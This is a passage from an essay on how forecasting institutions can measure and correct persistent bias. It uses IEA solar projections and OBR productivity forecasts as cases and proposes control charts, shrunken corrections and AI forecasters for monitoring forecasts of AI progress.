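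The laboratory results are hard to apply to AI, mainly because they depend on the strength of the evidence, which nobody knows for AI. NYU's *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (2023), the announcement of a talk by Imas, describes a model in which people overreact in complex settings with noisy evidence and underreact in simple ones with precise evidence. AI is complex, but a jump from 7% to 50% on a benchmark is hardly noisy evidence. The group effect and the arithmetic of benchmark scores are safer to apply to AI, because neither depends on whether laboratory participants think like AI researchers.

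We can't assume that AI forecasters will learn to do better. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) let people practise detecting changes in 12 environments. People improved significantly in some and hardly at all in others, depending largely on how consistent the feedback was. Forecasters get feedback on benchmark scores within months, but they have never had any on the full automation of labour.

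## How forecasting institutions can detect and correct drift

Forecasters may not correct their own drift even with good feedback, but an institution that keeps a record of their forecasts can measure the drift and adjust for it. Bodies that forecast energy and the economy have been trying to do this for years, though they have mostly been better at finding a bias than at removing it.

### Solar power, raised year after year

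In 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA) published a scenario that assumed governments would carry out the energy policies they had announced. It put the world's solar capacity in 2025 at 197 gigawatts (GW). The actual figure was 2,383 GW, twelve times as much, according to Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026).

Outsiders found the pattern by plotting successive editions of the IEA's forecasts on one chart. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the best-known of these charts, by the researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, but still assumed that annual installations would stay about the same. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?* found that the agency's five-year forecasts for all renewables also kept showing growth slowing down, although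 it had sped up every year for a decade.

In 2020 the agency changed its assumptions about what it costs to finance wind and solar projects, which raised its long-term figures considerably. The next year it raised its short-term forecast by another 25%, as Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reported.

*IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compares three IEA forecasts of the renewable capacity that the world would add from 2022 to 2026. The IEA forecast 1,092 GW in 2020, 1,496 GW in 2021 and about 1,920 GW in 2022. It attributed the last increase to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the policies that followed, which it could hardly have foreseen a year earlier.

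Even the 2022 forecast was too low, and the world passed it a year early. Figures in Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* imply that the world added about 3,040 GW from 2020 to 2025. Additions rose over that period, so the last four years must account for at least two-thirds of the total, or more than 2,000 GW.

In 2025 the IEA reversed direction and lowered its forecast slightly, mainly because of policy changes, according to its *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*. S&P Global (2025) reports that the agency removed 140 GW of solar and 57 GW of wind from its US forecast alone. The agency now expects 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). It will take years to find out whether the agency has removed the bias.

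Some of the IEA's other forecasts did not have this problem. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, compared its outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. Projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. The researchers aren't neutral, since they publish much higher solar projections of their own, but the contrast between demand and solar is too large for their bias to explain. Raising all the agency's forecasts to correct the solar ones would have made the accurate ones worse.

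### An assumption that produces errors

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the agency's own projections since 1994 with outcomes for 27 measures. The projections of solar generation missed by 46% on average, and about four-fifths were too low. Of those for coal-fired generation, 98% were too high. These errors are connected because all sources of electricity together have to meet total demand, so a projection with too much coal has too little of something else.

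Some of the solar error came from the EIA's rule of assuming that current laws will stay as they are and that temporary tax credits will end on schedule. Congress has repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar. A projection can correctly describe what would happen under current law and still mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast. AI forecasts can have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume that companies go as fast as they can. An institution that publishes such a date should also publish one without the assumption, because only the second can be scored however fast companies go.

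The EIA has significantly changed its model's inputs for renewables since 2015. Its summary table doesn't show whether the changes reduced errors, because it pools old and new projections. To find out, the agency would have to compare the errors of projections made before and after the changes at the same distance, such as three years ahead. It already publishes the spread of its errors for each distance up to 15 years, which helps readers judge how wide the range around a new projection should be.

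### Eight years without a big change

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the British government's official economic forecasts, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines borrowing in the financial year 2024–25, which came to £152 billion. The March 2023 forecast was £66 billion too low and the March 2024 forecast was £65 billion too low, so another year of information barely improved the forecast. This was partly because the government decided in autumn 2024, after both forecasts, to spend much more.

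The OBR tries to separate such decisions from outside shocks and from its own mistakes. It found that the 2022 rise in energy prices had pushed up wages and other prices more than it expected, so it changed some of its inflation equations. Another jump in energy prices in 2026 will test whether the revised equations are better.

The OBR took much longer to correct its forecasts of productivity, or output per hour worked. *The Missing Link*, from the economic research institute NIESR, finds that the OBR and most other forecasters have persistently expected too much productivity growth since 2010, mainly because they assumed growth would return to its average. *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) pointed out that the OBR had not significantly changed its judgement of trend productivity growth for eight years. In November 2025 the OBR cut the figure to 0.7% for 2026, rising to 1.0%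 by 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). It had published evaluations throughout those eight years, but nothing obliged it to act when its errors were repeatedly in the same direction.

Three Oxford specialists think the OBR could have acted sooner. In *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (2026), they blame the errors on a forecasting model built in the 1970s. But *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) argues that the OBR needn't wait for a new model, because it can quickly adjust its forecasts after an unexpected shift. The paper shows that this method would have forecast productivity better than the OBR did. The test favours the method, though, because the OBR's productivity forecasts were wrong in the same direction for so long.

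The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation rose far above its forecasts. His April 2024 review found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened sharply since the pandemic, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. Bernanke recommended replacing outdated software, making more use of scenarios, and having staff regularly identify large errors and their sources. The Bank has since given scenarios a bigger role. It is too early to say whether errors have fallen, because the Bank forecasts up to three years ahead and three years have not yet passed since any forecast made after the review.

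Comparing the Bank with its peers helped show that much of its error came from a shock nobody had expected. But comparison can't reveal a bias they all share. This is a serious limitation in AI forecasting, where many forecasters rely on the same measurements and on one another.

### A record that can show drift

An institution that forecasts AI should record every forecast with its date, exact wording, assumptions and a code identifying the forecaster. It should also state which release of the data it will use to judge the forecast. The OBR names the statistical releases it used, because economic figures are revised for years. AI results change too, as o3's FrontierMath score did when Epoch tested the released version of the model.

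Next, the institution needs questions that resolve soon. It could ask forecasters to predict the longest time horizon of any AI system at the end of March, June and December, and at the end of each of the next three years. The first results would arrive within months, while a question about 2035 would give none for nearly a decade. If the same people answer all the questions again every quarter, their answers about the later dates also provide the repeated forecasts of one event that Nordhaus's test requires.

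The later dates matter because a bias may not show up in short-term forecasts. In 2023 the OBR reviewed the 27 forecasts it had made since 2010. Conservative Way Forward, a campaign group, quotes the OBR's finding that there was "relatively little tendency to overoptimism or overpessimism" in the first two years of each forecast, but that medium-term forecasts overestimated growth and underestimated borrowing. An institution that forecasts AI only six months ahead could miss the same kind of error.

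Whenever a question resolves, the institution should record the outcome's percentile in the forecast, as Prieto did for Metaculus. Percentiles put a benchmark score and a company's revenue on the same scale. They are easier to add up when converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, where the 50th percentile is 0, the 84th is about 1 and the 97.7th is about 2.

The institution should also publish a trend baseline before each round and state which years it is based on. World solar capacity, for example, grew from 222 GW in 2015 to 710 GW in 2020. A baseline that assumed growth by the same factor over the next five years would have predicted 2,271 GW for 2025, within 5% of the actual figure. But growth at the 2020–2025 rate would bring capacity to about 8,000 GW in 2030. That would take some 5,600 GW of new solar in five years, far more than the IEA expects by 2031, so the baseline may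 now be the biased forecast.

Institutions could also compare their forecasts with the median of outside forecasts. City AM's *Make the OBR boring again* proposes tying the OBR's judgements to the median of independent forecasters, on the grounds that the median would adjust faster than a mechanical trend after a shock such as the pandemic. For AI, this would work only if the outside forecasters had reached their views separately.

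### Adding up the misses

Factories use *control charts* to notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment, and the same method works for forecasts. One kind, the *cumulative sum* chart, keeps a running total of errors in one direction:

new total = old total + *z* − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

Here *z* is the outcome's position in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps small, random errors from building up. The total can't go below zero, so a recent period of excessive optimism can't hide a later turn towards pessimism. A second chart, with the sign of *z* reversed, tracks errors in the other direction. When a total passes a level chosen beforehand, the chart gives an alarm.

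The superforecasters' four misses on AI in the 2022 tournament can illustrate the calculation:

| Result | Probability they gave | Standard deviations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 1.46 | 1.78 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.84 | 2.12 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 2.00 | 3.62 |

An alarm set at 3 would have gone off with the Olympiad result in July 2025, nearly three years after the tournament ended, and one set at 4 would not have gone off. This is only an illustration, because nobody chose an alarm level in 2022 and anyone who chooses one now already knows the results.

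The Olympiad figure is also rough because it converts a yes-or-no result, whether AI reached the gold standard, into a position on a bell curve. The top 2.3% of the curve begins at 2.00, but the average position within it is 2.37. Using the average would bring the total to 3.99, just short of the higher alarm. If AI had missed the gold standard, the entry calculated the same way would have been about −0.06, because a failure that forecasters thought 97.7% likely is very little evidence about them.

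The right alarm level depends on how many false alarms the institution can tolerate. If outcomes are independent and the forecaster is unbiased, an alarm at 3 goes off by chance about once in 118 outcomes, and an alarm at 4 about once in 340. With 40 outcomes a year, that means a false alarm roughly every three years or every eight and a half years, and twice as often if the institution watches for drift in both directions. The higher level delays detection only slightly. If forecasts are too low by one standard deviation, an alarm at 3 goes off after about six outcomes on average, and an alarm at 4 after about eight.

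### Four entries or one

These error rates don't hold when outcomes depend on one another, as benchmark scores do. The four values in the table add up to 5.62. If they were independent, an unbiased forecaster would have about a 1-in-400 chance of a total that high. The chance would be about 1 in 26 if each pair had a correlation of 0.5, and 1 in 12 if all four always moved together.

A sensible remedy is to combine results that share a cause into one entry. With a correlation of 0.5, the four misses count as a single outcome of 1.78 standard deviations, which brings the running total to only 1.28. The total would pass the alarm threshold of 3 after three such rounds in a row. The institution has to estimate the correlation from past results or guess it, and should do so before seeing the outcomes, because the value chosen can affect whether the alarm is triggered.

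The four forecasts are also dependent because the superforecasters made them all in 2022, with no chance to learn from one result before forecasting the next. Each miss was therefore further evidence about what they believed in 2022, not evidence that they kept making the same mistake. To detect continuing drift, the institution should chart each round of forecasts separately and check whether later rounds repeat earlier errors.

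An alarm should start an investigation but not automatically change the forecasts. Staff could check whether someone misread the question, whether an unforeseeable event caused the errors, and whether the baseline missed by as much. If the forecasts and the baseline were both too low, progress may have sped up. If only the forecasts were too low, the forecasters probably had a reason for departing from the trend, and that reason deserves a closer look.

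### Correcting by less than the measured bias

Suppose the investigation finds a real bias. The four misses averaged 1.4 standard deviations, but an institution that raised every forecast by that much would be treating a few connected results as if they were precise. The measured bias is partly bad luck, and luck won't repeat itself. A standard remedy is to multiply the measured bias by a weight:

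weight = *b*² / (*b*² + *e*²)

Here *b* is the typical size of the bias in forecasts of this kind, and *e* is the standard error of the measured bias. Suppose *b* is 0.5 standard deviations. With four results and a correlation of 0.5, *e*² is 0.625, so the weight is 0.29 and the correction is 0.4 standard deviations. If the panel's median forecast for a benchmark is 60% and its standard deviation is 10 points, the institution should publish 64%, not the 74% that the full correction would give. If the same average miss had come from forty independent results, the weight would be 0.91 and the corrected forecast 73%.

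The OBR's critics worry about overcorrection. While the OBR was considering its 2025 cut, Thwaites and Christensen noted that the latest productivity figures were, if anything, good news. The left-leaning think tank IPPR called a cut premature in *Navigating in the fog*. It noted that before the pandemic, statisticians typically revised annual productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points within three years of their first estimate. That is nearly as large as the 0.7% growth the OBR now expects in 2026. Economists quoted in City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* objected to assuming that productivity would stay almost stagnant forever. The critics may be wrong, but an institution that waits eight years and then makes one large change is more likely to make it just as the trend turns than one that makes small, regular corrections.

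Overcorrection would have hurt AI forecasters' accuracy too. Cotra's benchmark errors changed direction between 2025 and 2026, so a full correction after the first year would have made the second year's errors worse. A rule that raised all the superforecasters' technology forecasts would have worsened those on hydrogen and carbon capture, which were already too optimistic. An institution should therefore apply a correction only to the kind of question in which it found the bias.

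The institution should publish the original forecast next to the corrected one, with the size of the correction, the evidence for it and a date for reviewing it. This lets others check whether the correction helped. It also guards against correcting the same bias twice. If panel members hear that their forecasts run low, they may raise them on their own, and continuing to add the old correction will then make the published forecasts too high. The institution should therefore keep measuring bias in the original forecasts and reduce the correction as that bias shrinks.

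### When a benchmark fills up or a question changes

A bias can seem to disappear when benchmark scores get close to the maximum. Suppose forecasters always expect too little progress, and the record on a benchmark has reached 95%. Their forecasts can now be at most five points too low, and if faulty questions prevent any system from scoring above 96%, they may even look too optimistic. The institution should stop adding a benchmark to the chart well before that point, perhaps when the record reaches 90%.

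It should also add a replacement early enough for the two benchmarks to overlap for several rounds. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, and others whose owners strictly control access. New questions make it harder for systems to benefit from having seen the answers, but their difficulty can vary, which would look like a change in AI progress. Giving the same older AI system every new set of questions would reveal this, because its ability doesn't change.

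If an institution changes a question's wording, for example from "better than the median worker" to "better than every worker", it should ask the same people both versions in the same round. The difference between their answers measures the effect of the wording, and the institution can subtract it from the next reported revision. Half the panel could answer the old version first in case the order matters. Without this overlap, the institution should end the old series and start a new one.

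### Asking a machine every day

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s, and they want monitoring that resembles quantitative finance more than traditional technology forecasting. AI forecasters, unlike people, don't tire of answering the same question every day. They are usually ordinary language models with added software that makes them search for evidence and work through a question in stages.

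Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI superforecaster built by FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 in fees, and came out at 7%. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. At $8 per forecast, asking fifty questions every day would cost about $146,000 a year, and asking them weekly about $21,000.

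An AI forecaster can also answer a question without remembering its earlier answers or having a reputation for consistency to protect. An institution can ask it the same question ten times in one day to measure the kind of noise that can hide underreaction in a human panel.

People disagree about whether such systems forecast as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives language models 500 new questions every two weeks and updates their scores every night. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Extending the trend, they expected the models to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In 2026 the institute announced that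 several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, rejects Bastani and colleagues' comparison of their best model with superforecasters. The human scores came from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and update. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their best model and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they compared the two indirectly, using other models that had answered some of the same questions.

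Direct contests suggest a narrow gap between people and AI systems at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten reports that people took the first two places in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament and Preseen's system came third, and concludes that the best human and AI forecasters are too close to tell apart. But Good Judgment replies that professional forecasters have beaten language models by a large margin in every one of Metaculus's quarterly contests.

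The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of what happens is unpredictable and that people are already near the limit of how well such events can be forecast. Their prediction has no deadline and doesn't define "meaningfully", but naming a contest, a margin and a year would easily fix both problems.

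An AI forecaster's independence matters more than its accuracy for detecting drift. One that is somewhat less accurate than the best human forecasters could still reveal that their forecasts lag behind the evidence, but not if it copies them. Bastani and colleagues found that when their best model had access to a prediction market's price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. A monitor like this would drift along with the market. The institution should therefore withhold human forecasts from the monitor, as ForecastBench does in one of its two rankings. This is difficult if the monitor can search the web, where it may find those forecasts itself.

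Two AI forecasters that agree may not be independent, since both may use similar language models and read the same websites. The 7% and 8.8% forecasts for respiratory infections therefore confirm each other less than they seem to. Replacing the underlying model also changes the forecaster, so a jump in its forecast on the day of an upgrade may have nothing to do with the news. The institution can handle upgrades as it handles changed questions, by running the old and new versions together for a while.

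An institution also can't easily test a monitor on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how information about the future leaks into such tests. For example, a tester in 2025 might give a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knew the date of the test could infer that the answer was no, since otherwise the tester wouldn't have an answer yet. In one published set of test questions, at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason. Search engines also leak information, because they rank old pages using what later became important. An institution can avoid these leaks only by testing on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

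Paleka and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can win a contest by betting everything on one scenario. A system that assumed very fast AI progress would do very well or very badly on every benchmark. Ranking first in a single year would therefore be weak evidence that a system is a good monitor.

There is little evidence about how well AI forecasters predict developments in AI over many years. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, and they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. The blog's author doubted that the systems were good at questions so far from those they had been tested on. This doubt is reasonable, but the author's own movement is working towards such a treaty, which is a motive to discount low forecasts. Only scored forecasts could settle the matter. For now, AI forecasters are most useful for questions that resolve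 within months, because institutions can soon measure their errors.

### What AI forecasting groups already do

Several groups already take parts of this procedure:

| Step | Who does it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dated forecasts | Metaculus, the AI Futures Project, LEAP | The same wording and assumptions throughout |
| Ask ladders of questions | Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind, with four yearly deadlines | Deadlines only months apart |
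| Record where outcomes fell | Steinhardt, and Prieto for Metaculus | Continuous records instead of occasional reviews |
| Compare with a baseline | The Forecasting Research Institute | A baseline published before each round |
| Run a control chart | None of the reviews described here includes one | An alarm level chosen in advance |
| Correct for measured bias | The AI Futures Project, which stretches its scenario to fit the observed pace | A correction smaller than the measured gap |
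| Publish the reasons | The AI Futures Project, Steinhardt, Todd, Cotra | A later check on whether the correction helped |

LEAP could probably adopt the whole procedure soonest, because it already questions the same people every month and has begun to repeat questions. It would need to repeat more questions, with deadlines a few months apart, and publish the rules for its chart before it has the results. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. An AI company could supply data that outsiders lack, but it shouldn't choose the alarm level or decide whether an alarm was false.
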